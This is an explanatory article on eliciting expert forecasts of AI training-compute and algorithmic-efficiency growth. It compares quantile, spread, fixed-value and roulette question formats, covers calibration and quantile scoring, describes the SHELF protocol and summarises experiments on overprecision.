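# How to Ask Experts About Growth in AI Training Compute and Algorithmic Efficiency: Quantiles, Spreads and Calibration

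## Growth rates, priors and calibration

Expert elicitation means asking experts to estimate an uncertain quantity and turning their answers into a probability distribution. AI forecasters use it particularly to estimate how fast developers increase the compute used to train their largest models, and how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Both growth rates compound, so an error that looks small over one year is large by the fifth. A model of AI progress therefore needs a distribution for each rate as well as a best guess.

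Whoever runs the elicitation can ask an expert for the growth rate that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below, for a best guess with a margin around it, or for the probability that growth will exceed a fixed figure. The expert's answers should all reflect the same belief, but in practice they can be inconsistent. No published experiment seems to have compared percentile questions with guess-and-margin questions on growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from the mathematics of the formats, experiments on other subjects and the record of earlier forecasts.

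### Compute, efficiency and their units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It triples when a new model matches an old one with a third of the training compute. Despite the name, algorithms may account for only part of the gain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho credits much of it to better training data and prefers the term "software progress".

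Effective compute joins the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

If a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2024, the model has 10^27 FLOP of effective compute in 2024 terms, which is how much a developer with 2024 methods would have needed to match it. Multiplying compute by efficiency in this way works only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states this condition explicitly, and some recent experiments cast doubt on whether it holds.

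Growth in any of these quantities can take several forms. For growth of 4x a year the conversions are:

- growth factor to orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) a year: log10(4) = 0.60
- growth factor to doubling time: 12 months × log(2) ÷ log(4) = 6 months
- doubling time back to growth factor: 2^(12 ÷ 6) = 4
- growth factor to log points, the natural logarithm that economists favour: ln(4) = 1.39

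For efficiency, researchers often quote a halving time, the time it takes for the compute requirement to fall by half, and the same arithmetic applies. Growth factors can be multiplied and OOMs added, but doubling times can't be combined in either way. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 OOM. Training compute then doubles every 5.2 months, efficiency every 7.6 months, and effective compute every 3.1 months.

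### How fast each has grown

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026). An undated Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for this rate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives about 5x. Estimates over shorter periods are much noisier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites growth of around 4.5x a year since 2010, but its footnote gives Epoch's 90% interval for 2022 to 2024 alone as 1.5x to 11.8x, because most estimates for the largest recent runs are informal.

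There is no comparable agreement on efficiency. Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 8 months. That is 2^(12 ÷ 8), or 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to growth between 1.8x and 5.3x a year. Ho reports in the Epoch AI essay that the interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x after the data were updated. He also accepts that a criticism by Parker Whitfill of MIT could be devastating. Whitfill pointed out that the method treats all laboratories as equally advanced at any one date, and argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

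Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round a different weakness, which is that most tests become too easy within a year or two. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and fitted the line

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and a rising b means better methods. To separate the two, k was estimated within families of models that share a training recipe, namely three generations of Meta's LLaMA. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain is exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x. Because the exponent is divided by k, small errors in k can change the result substantially. The LLaMA 2 models give k = 0.20 and a gain of 4x a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and a gain of 20x. Across all three families,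 the plausible range is 1x to 50x.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope is 16x a year, and the mean, using the author's subjective weights, is about 60x. Lines like these rest on a handful of points, so their slopes can be unreliable. The Epoch AI essay gives an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute, so a line through those two models implies progress of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

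Other estimates are lower. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate roughly 3.5x a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about 3x from the cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The most recent pooled figure, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is a baseline of 0.92 log points, or 2.5x a year. He gives half the weight to that kind of running-cost estimate and divides the rest among three studies of training.

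| Source | What the figure describes | Central value per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.8x–5.3x; later 1.5x–64x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Compute for a given capability score | 6x | 1x–50x |
| MIRI (2025) | Compute to match a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16x or 60x | author expects 20x for the next year, 80% interval 2x–200x |
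| Epoch AI (February 2026) | All training, including post-training; Ho's own judgement | 10x | 80% interval 2x–50x |
| Tadepalli (October 2026) | Fixed tasks, half the weight on running costs | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

Training compute is easier to measure than algorithmic efficiency because it is a count. An outsider can roughly estimate it by working out how many chips a developer used, how fast they ran and for how long. Measuring efficiency requires comparing models, and each model needs a compute estimate, a measure of capability and a release date. Errors in both the compute estimates and the capability measure therefore affect the efficiency estimates. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without the skill carrying over to other work. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a reasoning assistant, is mostly missing from the figures because little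 public data exists on how much compute it takes.

Estimates also depend on how algorithmic progress is defined, which better data alone would not fix. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Epoch AI essay puts the compute saving in those experiments at 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If savings grow with the size of the training run, some of what looks like a series of new inventions is a few old ones saving more compute as developers scale up. The conclusions extrapolate a long way, from experiments that stopped at 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23. Still, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) shows how much two answers from one data set can differ. Methods that all developers share improved efficiency by only 7.5x over its whole sample period,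 while frontier compute grew nearly 5,000x. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000x when techniques specific to particular firms and models are also counted. Experts who answer "3x" and "60x" may therefore agree on the facts but have understood the question differently.

### Why ask people at all

For training compute, the obvious alternative to asking experts is to extrapolate the past trend. Over a year or two, that is hard to beat. Over five years, spending, chip supply and the length of training runs cannot keep pace with the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5x a year. At that rate, if a frontier run costs $100 million today, one in five years would cost about $50 billion. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with 5x a year for frontier training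 compute. The largest developers have made up the difference by using a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projects that within a few years this share may be so large that their growth depends on total chip production. Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4x a year, and Epoch AI calculates that they will reach the longest duration that makes economic sense, about nine months, around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to 3.6x.

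Powering larger training runs takes time. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, and a site of that size takes about two years to build, so companies are now starting on the sites for the record runs of late 2028. People who follow those projects have information that the trend line lacks. Data are another limit, because the stock of good human-written text is finite and nobody can be sure how far synthetic text can replace it. These limits don't prove that a slowdown is near. Epoch AI still thinks the main trends look set to continue through 2030. Whitfill and colleagues, using OpenAI's own spending projections, forecast that the company's compute will grow at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Choosing between these views takes judgement about investors, utilities and chip factories.

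Algorithmic efficiency is hard to extrapolate because even its past growth rate is disputed. Growth of 2.5x a year gives a gain of about 16x over three years, while 60x a year gives 216,000x. Efficiency growth may also depend on compute growth. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, finding better methods requires experiments and experiments require compute, so a slowdown in compute slows efficiency too. On the other hand, AI systems that do AI research could make efficiency grow faster than it has at any time in the historical record. Ho, in the Epoch AI essay, is sceptical of a gain of five orders of magnitude in one year but still gives it roughly a 15% chance.

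The published numbers already depend on judgement. The 60x in the table and the 2.5x both depend on the weights their author chose. Ho says his own 10x might change with the day and with what he had for breakfast. Elicitation at least makes such judgements explicit and gathers them from more than one person.

### Priors, quantiles and spreads

A prior is the probability distribution that a model starts from before it takes in new data. Models of AI timelines need one for each growth rate, and Epoch AI set several of the priors in its 2023 model by polling its own staff. The choice of prior can decide the result. Tadepalli simulated whether AI research by AI systems would accelerate without any growth in compute or human staff. Research accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

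A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability. The 90th percentile is the quantile for 90%, and the median is the quantile for 50%. A spread is a single statement of uncertainty around a best guess, such as a standard deviation, "plus or minus 2" or "within a factor of 2". For example, Ho's best guess for efficiency growth is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Expressed as quantiles, with a 10% probability on each side of the interval, this is a 10th percentile of 2x, a median of 10x and a 90th percentile of 50x. Expressed as a spread, it is "10x, within a factor of 5, with 80% confidence".

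Both of these are answers to fixed-probability questions when the elicitor names the probability and the expert supplies the value. In a fixed-value question, the elicitor names 50x and the expert supplies the 10% chance of exceeding it. Ho's numbers fit all of these forms because his interval is symmetric in ratio terms: 50 is five times 10, and 10 is five times 2. Lognormal distributions have this symmetry because the logarithm of a lognormal variable follows a bell curve. Modellers often choose them for growth factors, which cannot be negative and have a long upper tail.

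Respondents may be AI specialists, experts in neighbouring fields such as economics, or superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists who ranked among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and they usually have no special training in AI.

### Calibration, sharpness and the quantile score

A forecaster is calibrated when her stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and 80% of her 80% intervals contain the true value. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the hit rate. Overprecision means giving intervals that are too narrow for the stated confidence. Its usual sign is a low hit rate, such as 50% on 80% intervals, although intervals of reasonable width in the wrong place can produce the same result.

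Estimating a forecaster's hit rate reliably takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 80% intervals will capture the true value in six or fewer of them about 12% of the time. Few questions about AI growth rates are independent, since compute growth in 2027 and in 2028 will depend on many of the same data centres and investors. A single surprise or lucky guess can therefore affect the results of several questions at once.

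Forecasts can also be well calibrated but uninformative. Suppose someone gives 80% intervals for the yearly growth of a hundred technologies, and answers "1.01x to 10x" every time because eighty of the hundred fall in that range. Exactly 80% of the intervals are right, but for training compute the range runs from near stagnation to a tenfold rise, which a planner could have guessed without asking. The forecast lacks sharpness, which is how narrow a forecast is, whether or not it proves right. A good forecaster gives the narrowest intervals she can while staying calibrated.

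The quantile score, or pinball loss, combines the two in one number, and lower is better. If a forecaster states the value q for the quantile with probability p, and the outcome is y, the penalty is

p × (y − q) if the outcome is above q

(1 − p) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

Suppose a forecaster says that the 90th percentile for compute growth is 6x a year. If growth turns out to be 5x, the penalty is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If it turns out to be 8x, the penalty is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The penalty per unit is nine times as large when growth is above the stated value as when it is below. Raising the stated value slightly therefore adds 0.1 per unit to the penalty if growth is below it and subtracts 0.9 per unit if growth is above it. These effects balance when the forecaster believes growth is nine times as likely to be below the stated value as above it, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty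 by stating their real 90th percentile.

For an 80% interval one adds the penalties for its two ends, the 10th and 90th percentiles. The sum simplifies to a tenth of the interval's width plus the distance, if any, by which the outcome falls outside. Here are three invented forecasts for a year in which compute grows 5x, or 0.70 OOM:

| 80% interval | Width (OOM) | Miss (OOM) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
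| 3x to 8x | 0.43 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 6x to 8x | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 1x to 1,000x | 3.00 | 0 | 0.30 |

The widest interval gets the largest penalty even though it contains the true value. Its penalty is seven times that of the interval from 3x to 8x. It also scores worse than the narrow interval that missed, because that one missed by only a little. The size of these gaps depends on the unit. Scoring the same forecasts in growth factors instead of OOM gives penalties of 0.5, 1.2 and 99.9.

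## How each format turns answers into a distribution

Experts' answers contain much less information than a complete distribution, so the modeller fills in the rest by assuming a shape. The answers range from two numbers, a best guess and a spread, to about twenty chips placed in bins.

Suppose an elicitor asks two experts, Ana and Ben, how much the training compute of the largest AI models will grow per year, on average, over the next five years. Ana gives a 10th percentile of 2x, a median of 4x and a 90th percentile of 8x. Ben says "4x, within a factor of 2".

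### Quantiles

Ana's answers are three points on a cumulative distribution, the curve that shows the probability that growth is at or below each value. Her curve passes through 10% at 2x, 50% at 4x and 90% at 8x. She puts a 40% chance on growth between 4x and 8x, but she hasn't said how much of that probability is close to 4x, or how far above 8x growth might go.

A lognormal distribution fills both gaps with two parameters, the mean of the logarithm and its standard deviation, sigma:

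mean of the log = ln(median)

sigma = ln(90th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.2816

The number 1.2816 comes from the normal distribution, 90% of which lies below the point 1.2816 standard deviations above its mean. For Ana, the mean of the log is ln(4) = 1.39 and sigma is ln(8 ÷ 4) ÷ 1.2816 = 0.54. Every other quantile then follows from

quantile = median × exp(z × sigma)

where z is the number of standard deviations for that probability, such as 0.674 for the 75th percentile and 1.645 for the 95th. Ana's quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) come out at 2.8x and 5.8x, and her 95th percentile at 9.7x. The curve also gives a 0.5% chance that compute shrinks.

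These formulas don't use her 10th percentile. That does no harm here, because 4 is twice 2 and 8 is twice 4, which is the symmetry a lognormal assumes. If her 10th percentile had been 3x instead of 2x, the same curve would put a 30% chance on growth below 3x, rather than her 10%.

### A best guess and a spread

Ben's answer is quicker to give, but the modeller has to decide what "within a factor of 2" means. The word "factor" suggests a range that is symmetric in ratios, so a lognormal with a median of 4x is a reasonable choice. But the range could cover one standard deviation either side (about 68% of the probability), an 80% interval or a 95% interval.

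| Reading of "within a factor of 2" | Sigma | 80% range per year | Upper end compounded over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | ln(2) ÷ 1 = 0.69 | 1.6x–9.7x | 87,000-fold |
| 80% interval | ln(2) ÷ 1.2816 = 0.54 | 2x–8x | 33,000-fold |
| 95% interval | ln(2) ÷ 1.96 = 0.35 | 2.5x–6.3x | 9,900-fold |

The largest five-year figure is nearly nine times the smallest, even though they all come from the same answer by Ben. Compounding the upper ends like this is correct only because the elicitor asked for average growth over the whole period. If Ana's percentiles had described single years, and each year were independent of the others, fast and slow years would partly cancel out, and the 90th percentile for total growth over five years would be about 4,800-fold instead of 33,000-fold.

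"4x plus or minus 2" suggests a normal distribution, which is symmetric in differences. If the 2 is a standard deviation, no growth (1x) is 1.5 standard deviations below the best guess, so the distribution puts 6.7% on compute not growing. That includes 2.3% on a growth factor below zero, which is impossible. The upper tail is shorter than Ana's, with a 90th percentile of 6.6x.

People with statistical training can still interpret the same interval differently. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 researchers who had published articles in psychology, neuroscience and medicine adjusted a graph until two averages with error bars seemed just significantly different. Many did not adequately distinguish 95% confidence intervals from standard error bars, which are about half as long.

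The term "standard deviation" also confuses people who use it at work. Daniel Goldstein and Nassim Taleb told 87 finance professionals and students that an asset moved by 1% a day on average, up or down, and asked for the standard deviation of its returns. Decision Science News (2007) reproduces the question. Only three answered correctly, according to CXO Advisory, and answers that were too low outnumbered those that were too high by 6.5 to 1. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is 1.25 times the average move, because squaring gives large moves extra weight. An expert who reports her average error, ignoring sign, as a standard deviation therefore makes her distribution a fifth too narrow.

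An expert may also give a spread for the wrong quantity when estimating growth rates. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year reflects uncertainty about the average rate since 2020. If Ben used it as his spread for the next five years, he would be describing uncertainty about the past, and future growth could easily fall outside it. Drug developers have met the reverse mistake. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) warns that experts asked about a drug's true effect may add in the random variation of a clinical trial.

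Even the "best guess" is ambiguous, since it could be the median, the mean or the most likely value. These coincide for a normal distribution, but in Ana's lognormal the most likely value is 3.0x, the median is 4x and the mean is 4.6x. If Ben's 4x is his most likely value and his sigma is also 0.54, then his median is 5.4x. Over five years, this makes the median forecast more than four times what it would be if 4x were his median. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), can add to the ambiguity by advising elicitors who want a median to ask for the most likely value instead, to avoid confusing the expert.

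The same guide reviews experiments in which people looked at samples and estimated their statistics. They judged proportions and medians well but variability badly. The higher the average of the numbers, the less variable people judged them to be. Forecasters have no sample to look at, but Dstl expects them to have the same difficulty.

Ben can remove the ambiguity by giving a confidence level and confirming that 4x is his median. If he says "4x, within a factor of 2, with 80% confidence", the lognormal fitted to his answer is identical to Ana's. Alternatively, the elicitor can ask him how likely growth is to fall between 2x and 8x. If he answers 68%, the factor of 2 is one standard deviation, and 80% or 95% would identify the other readings in the table. *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow replacements, asked surgeons a similar question to estimate the standard deviation of patients'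 pain scores. The surgeons judged what proportion of patients would score between the median and ten points above it.

Once the question is clear, a spread is a convenient format because it needs only two numbers and suits experts who already think in error bars. For a model with dozens of uncertain inputs, it may be the only practical way to get a distribution for each. The European Food Safety Authority recommends a quick version, which Tony O'Hagan describes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019). The team running the elicitation gives each input a best estimate m and a margin s, so that the true value is "likely" to lie between m − s and m + s. They run the model with every input at its best estimate, then move one input at a time to each end of its range. The team asks experts for a full elicitation only of inputs that change the result substantially. For the others, a normal distribution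 with mean m and standard deviation s is good enough.

Growth in algorithmic efficiency would probably need full elicitation, since the results of Tadepalli's simulations depended so heavily on that growth. Asking for less may also save little time. A triangular distribution needs only a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, but Dstl says its recommended methods yield more detail in virtually the same time.

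### Probabilities for fixed values

Suppose the elicitor names the growth rates instead. If Ana answers from the same beliefs and rounds to the nearest 5%, she gives a 70% chance of growth above 3x, 35% for growth above 5x and 5% for growth above 10x. These are again points on her cumulative distribution, and any two of them determine a lognormal:

sigma = ln(higher value ÷ lower value) ÷ (z for the higher value − z for the lower value)

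With a 30% chance of growth below 3x and 65% below 5x, the z values are −0.52 and 0.39. Sigma is therefore ln(5 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.91 = 0.56, and the median is 4.0x. Rounding has barely changed the result here, but it can have a larger effect in the tail. With a median of 4x, a 5% chance of exceeding 10x implies a 90th percentile of 8.2x. If Ana rounds the 5% up to 10%, the 90th percentile becomes 10x.

The elicitor needs a rough idea of the answer before choosing the values. If he asks Ana only about 20x and 50x, she will say "almost zero" to both, and he will learn little about her median. The values he chooses can also influence what she believes. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses how likely it was that the 2011 census counted more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was that it counted more than 8 million. About 90 people saw each question first. On average,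 those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities to both questions, because the first number they saw served as an anchor. The participants weren't a random sample of any population, but the pattern recurred in each of the ten courses, with one exception. An elicitor who starts by asking about 10x growth may likewise raise every later answer.

The elicitor can reduce this risk by calculating the values from the expert's own answers. In the version that Dstl describes, the expert first gives a lowest value, a highest value and a median. The elicitor then asks how likely the outcome is to fall below the point one third of the way from the median to the lowest value, and how likely it is to fall above the point one third of the way from the median to the highest. If Ana's range is 1x to 16x and her median is 4x, these points are 3x and 8x. Her answers would be 30% and 10%.

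Fixed values are most useful when a decision depends on a particular threshold. If a planner wants to know how likely compute is to grow faster than 5x a year, they can use Ana's 35% directly, without fitting a curve.

Health economists call this the fixed interval method and call quantile questions the variable interval method, as in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*.

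### Chips in bins

In this format, the elicitor divides the range of possible outcomes into bins and the expert distributes chips among them. With 20 chips, each one represents a 5% probability. Gore introduced the method in 1987, according to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), and practitioners call it roulette. Suppose there are ten bins between 1x and 11x. If Ana rounds her beliefs to whole chips, she might place them like this:

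| Growth per year | 1–2x | 2–3x | 3–4x | 4–5x | 5–6x | 6–7x | 7–8x | 8–9x | 9–10x | 10–11x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The modeller can use this histogram directly, spreading each bin's probability evenly across the bin. This gives growth above 10x no probability, while Ana's lognormal gives it a 4.5% chance. Alternatively, the modeller can add up the chips from left to right and fit a curve to the running totals. *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity* (2017) takes this approach for another ratio. The authors fit both a lognormal and a gamma distribution (another skewed curve for positive quantities), and choose the one with the smaller sum of squared differences from the expert's cumulative probabilities. They expect little difference between the two in most practical cases. Ana's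 running totals are 10% at 2x, 50% at 4x and 90% at 8x, so a lognormal fitted to them is close to the one from her percentiles.

With twenty chips, each worth 5%, an expert cannot express a 1% chance. More chips and narrower bins give a finer picture but take more effort. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also notes this trade-off.

The choice of bins can affect the answers, because people tend to spread probability too evenly across the categories they see. O'Hagan tested this by asking course participants how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. The lowest category, "less than 60", received an average probability of 7.7%. When he split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two parts together received 10.4%. The sample was small, but earlier experiments had found the same tendency.

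For growth factors, the effect depends on whether the bins are equal in width or in ratio. An expert who spread her chips evenly over ten equal-width bins from 1x to 11x would have a median of 6x. If the bins instead ran from 1x to 16x, with each upper edge 1.41 times the lower edge, an even spread would give a median of 4x. Real experts' answers fall between an even spread and their actual beliefs, so equal-width bins would pull Ana's distribution upwards, while equal-ratio bins would widen it without changing its median.

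### Skew, contradictions and tails

A two-parameter curve can always fit two numbers exactly, so Ben's answer can't be used to test whether the lognormal is wrong for him. A third quantile makes a check possible. If Ana's percentiles were 3x, 4x and 8x, the upper side of her distribution would be more than twice as wide as the lower side even on a log scale, and no lognormal would match all three. A lognormal shifted along the axis could match them, but it would start at 2.67x, and Ana never said that slower growth was impossible.

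The number of points used to fit a distribution can change the result even if the expert doesn't change her mind. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) obtained three quantiles from each expert and fitted distributions using either all three or only two points. The two-point distributions had wider intervals.

More answers also reveal contradictions. Suppose Ana keeps her original percentiles and adds quartiles of 3.8x and 4.2x. She has put half of her probability into a very narrow band, with long tails on both sides. She may think that growth will stay almost exactly on trend unless something disrupts it, or she may have misunderstood what a quartile is. She would contradict herself more plainly if she gave a 25% chance of growth above 8x after naming 8x as her 90th percentile. In either case the elicitor can ask her about it, which he has no reason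 to do with Ben.

No format reveals the shape of the tail beyond the last point that the elicitor asks about. A log Student-t distribution is like a lognormal but has heavier tails. With three degrees of freedom, a common default that makes the tails very heavy, it can match all three of Ana's percentiles exactly:

| Percentile | Lognormal | Log Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2x | 2x |
| 50th | 4x | 4x |
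| 90th | 8x | 8x |
| 95th | 9.7x | 10.8x |
| 99th | 14x | 27x |
| 99.9th | 21x | 302x |

Over five years, the two 99th percentiles compound to growth of about 550,000-fold and 15 million-fold. The log Student-t also has an infinite mean, so a few extreme draws will dominate any average over simulated growth rates.

Asking about more extreme percentiles moves the last known point outwards, but experts may not be able to answer reliably. O'Hagan asked people to imagine driving a taxi customer to Heathrow on a Friday evening, a journey that normally took 33 minutes. Some were first asked for a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others for a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. When they came to the other question, they moved up or down from their first answer. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people hear "95%" as "very likely".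 If Ana does the same, the elicitor can't treat her 95th and 99th percentiles as different points on her curve.

### The SHELF protocol

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a set of documents, templates and software that O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley for running elicitations. Because of results like the taxi experiment, it avoids relying on extreme percentiles. Its quartile method starts by asking the expert for a plausible range, wide enough that she would be very surprised if the true value fell outside it. The elicitor tests the range by asking her to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. If she would believe the report, the range is too narrow. This step makes her think about extreme outcomes before she settles on a central value, and the software doesn't treat the ends of the range as quantiles.

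The expert then gives her median, followed by her quartiles. The elicitor can avoid technical language by asking for equally likely outcomes. Having chosen 4x as her median, Ana would look for the value that divides the range below it so that she'd be equally happy to bet on either part. That is 2.8x, and the same question about the range above 4x gives 5.8x. Every number comes from her, so the elicitor doesn't introduce any anchors. For quartiles, the lognormal formula becomes

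sigma = ln(75th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 0.6745

Experts may find quartiles easier to judge than extreme percentiles, but the modeller must then extrapolate further into the tail. If Ana rounds her upper quartile to 6x instead of 5.5x, her fitted 90th percentile rises from 7.3x to 8.6x. The choice of curve also matters more. In a worked example, the SHELF software fits several curves to one set of quartiles for a candidate's share of the vote (25%, 30% and 40%). Three of them match the quartiles about equally well but give different 95th percentiles: 50% of the vote for a normal distribution, 55% for a lognormal and 64% for a log Student-t.

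The software fits each curve by minimising the squared differences between the expert's cumulative probabilities and the curve's. It can also select the best fit automatically, but that choice needs checking. SHELF's *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities* warns that with only three answers, the skew-normal is likely to fit best because it has three parameters to adjust. A skew-normal allows negative values, which make no sense for a growth factor. The modeller can avoid them by choosing the lognormal and setting its lower limit to zero, then show the expert the fitted 5th and 95th percentiles so that she can object.

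SHELF's roulette method also starts with the plausible range, which the elicitor divides into about ten bins. Practitioners disagree about whether it is better than quartiles. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development* describes a pilot in which some experts misunderstood quartiles and ended up with U-shaped distributions that they didn't believe. This can happen when the quartiles are too close to the ends of the range. With a range of 1x to 10x and quartiles of 1.5x and 9x, half of the probability falls in the narrow strips from 1x to 1.5x and from 9x to 10x. Training helped but didn't solve the problem, so the drug developers running the pilot switched to roulette, which their experts found more intuitive. Roulette also lets an expert see the distribution's shape as she builds it with chips on a grid, an advantage noted in *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation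 Procedure for Correlations*.

O'Hagan warns that experts may arrange chips into a pleasing shape instead of thinking about each probability. He also expects some bias from people spreading chips too evenly. SHELF's guidance favours quartiles, or tertiles, which divide the range into three equally likely parts. The two positions rest largely on experience of running elicitations. Experiments that measure how often each format's intervals contain the truth are a better test. MATCH, an online tool hosted by the University of Nottingham, accepts either kind of answer and fits a lognormal or another curve to it.

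When several experts take part in SHELF, they answer privately, discuss their differences and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe. The elicitor may propose values and ask for probabilities only at this last stage, because by then the discussion has produced so many numbers that a few more are unlikely to act as anchors. The elicitor chooses three values, avoiding any that the group would probably give exactly 50%, because 50% is too easy an answer.

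O'Hagan used the full procedure in 2014 to forecast how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035. The software first fitted a Student-t distribution to the group's three probabilities. O'Hagan and the experts rejected it because it was symmetric and their answers were skewed. They chose a lognormal shifted to start at −2%, which ruled out any larger fall in the rate. O'Hagan pointed this out, and the experts agreed that a larger fall was unlikely enough to ignore.

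## Experiments that compare question formats

Psychologists test question formats by asking people to estimate known quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and counting how often their intervals contain the true value. They usually find severe overprecision. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time. Changing the question can reduce overprecision, sometimes by a lot, but no format has reliably eliminated it.

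### One range or two limits

Soll and Klayman (2004) asked for 80% intervals in two ways. Some questions asked for a range that people were 80% sure contained the answer, and others asked for a low number that they were 90% sure the answer was above and a high number that they were 90% sure it was below. The two limits also leave 80% between them, so a consistent person should give much the same interval both times. The single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the pairs of limits 57%, according to *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote.

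Hit rates are easier to compare when converted to interval widths. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the best guess, an 80% interval has to extend 1.28 standard deviations to each side. An interval that contains the true value 39% of the time extends only 0.51, so it is 40% as wide as it should be. A hit rate of 57% corresponds to 62% of the right width. Soll and Klayman similarly report that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

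Errors of that size matter for growth rates because they compound. Suppose Ana's calibrated interval for annual growth in training compute would be "2x to 8x". An interval 40% as wide on a log scale would be "3.0x to 5.3x", and one 62% as wide would be "2.6x to 6.1x". Over five years, the upper ends of the narrower intervals compound to about 4,100-fold and 8,700-fold, compared with 33,000-fold for the calibrated interval.

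Some of the shortfall could come from inconsistency. People whose intervals are the right width on average, but too narrow on some questions and too wide on others, will still have a low hit rate, because narrowing an interval lowers the hit rate more than widening it by the same amount raises it. For example, if half of someone's 80% intervals are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide, the hit rates are 48% and 95%, which average 71%. Soll and Klayman found that this variation contributes to overconfidence, but that the main cause is intervals that are systematically too narrow. They also found large differences between subject areas.

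Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, took the separation of the two limits further by asking different groups for each. One group gave both ends of a range, a second gave only an upper limit, and a third gave only a lower limit. Combining the limits from the second and third groups produced a wider interval than the first group gave. They also got wider intervals by asking for improbable values instead of a range that probably contained the answer. An elicitor could ask Ana to name a growth rate so high that compute is unlikely to grow faster. SHELF's question about the plausible range works similarly.

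### The same interval at any confidence

Across their five experiments, Teigen and Jørgensen found that people gave intervals of roughly the same width whether the instructions asked for high or low confidence, in numbers or in words. When asked how sure they were of intervals meant to be 90% certain, people sometimes said 50% or less, and the hit rates were even lower.

If people give equally wide intervals whatever confidence level is requested, their measured overconfidence depends on that level. Intervals that contain the true value half the time are well calibrated as 50% intervals but far too narrow as 90% intervals. Teigen and Jørgensen found much less overconfidence for 50% intervals. In experiments by Budescu and Du (2007), 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide.

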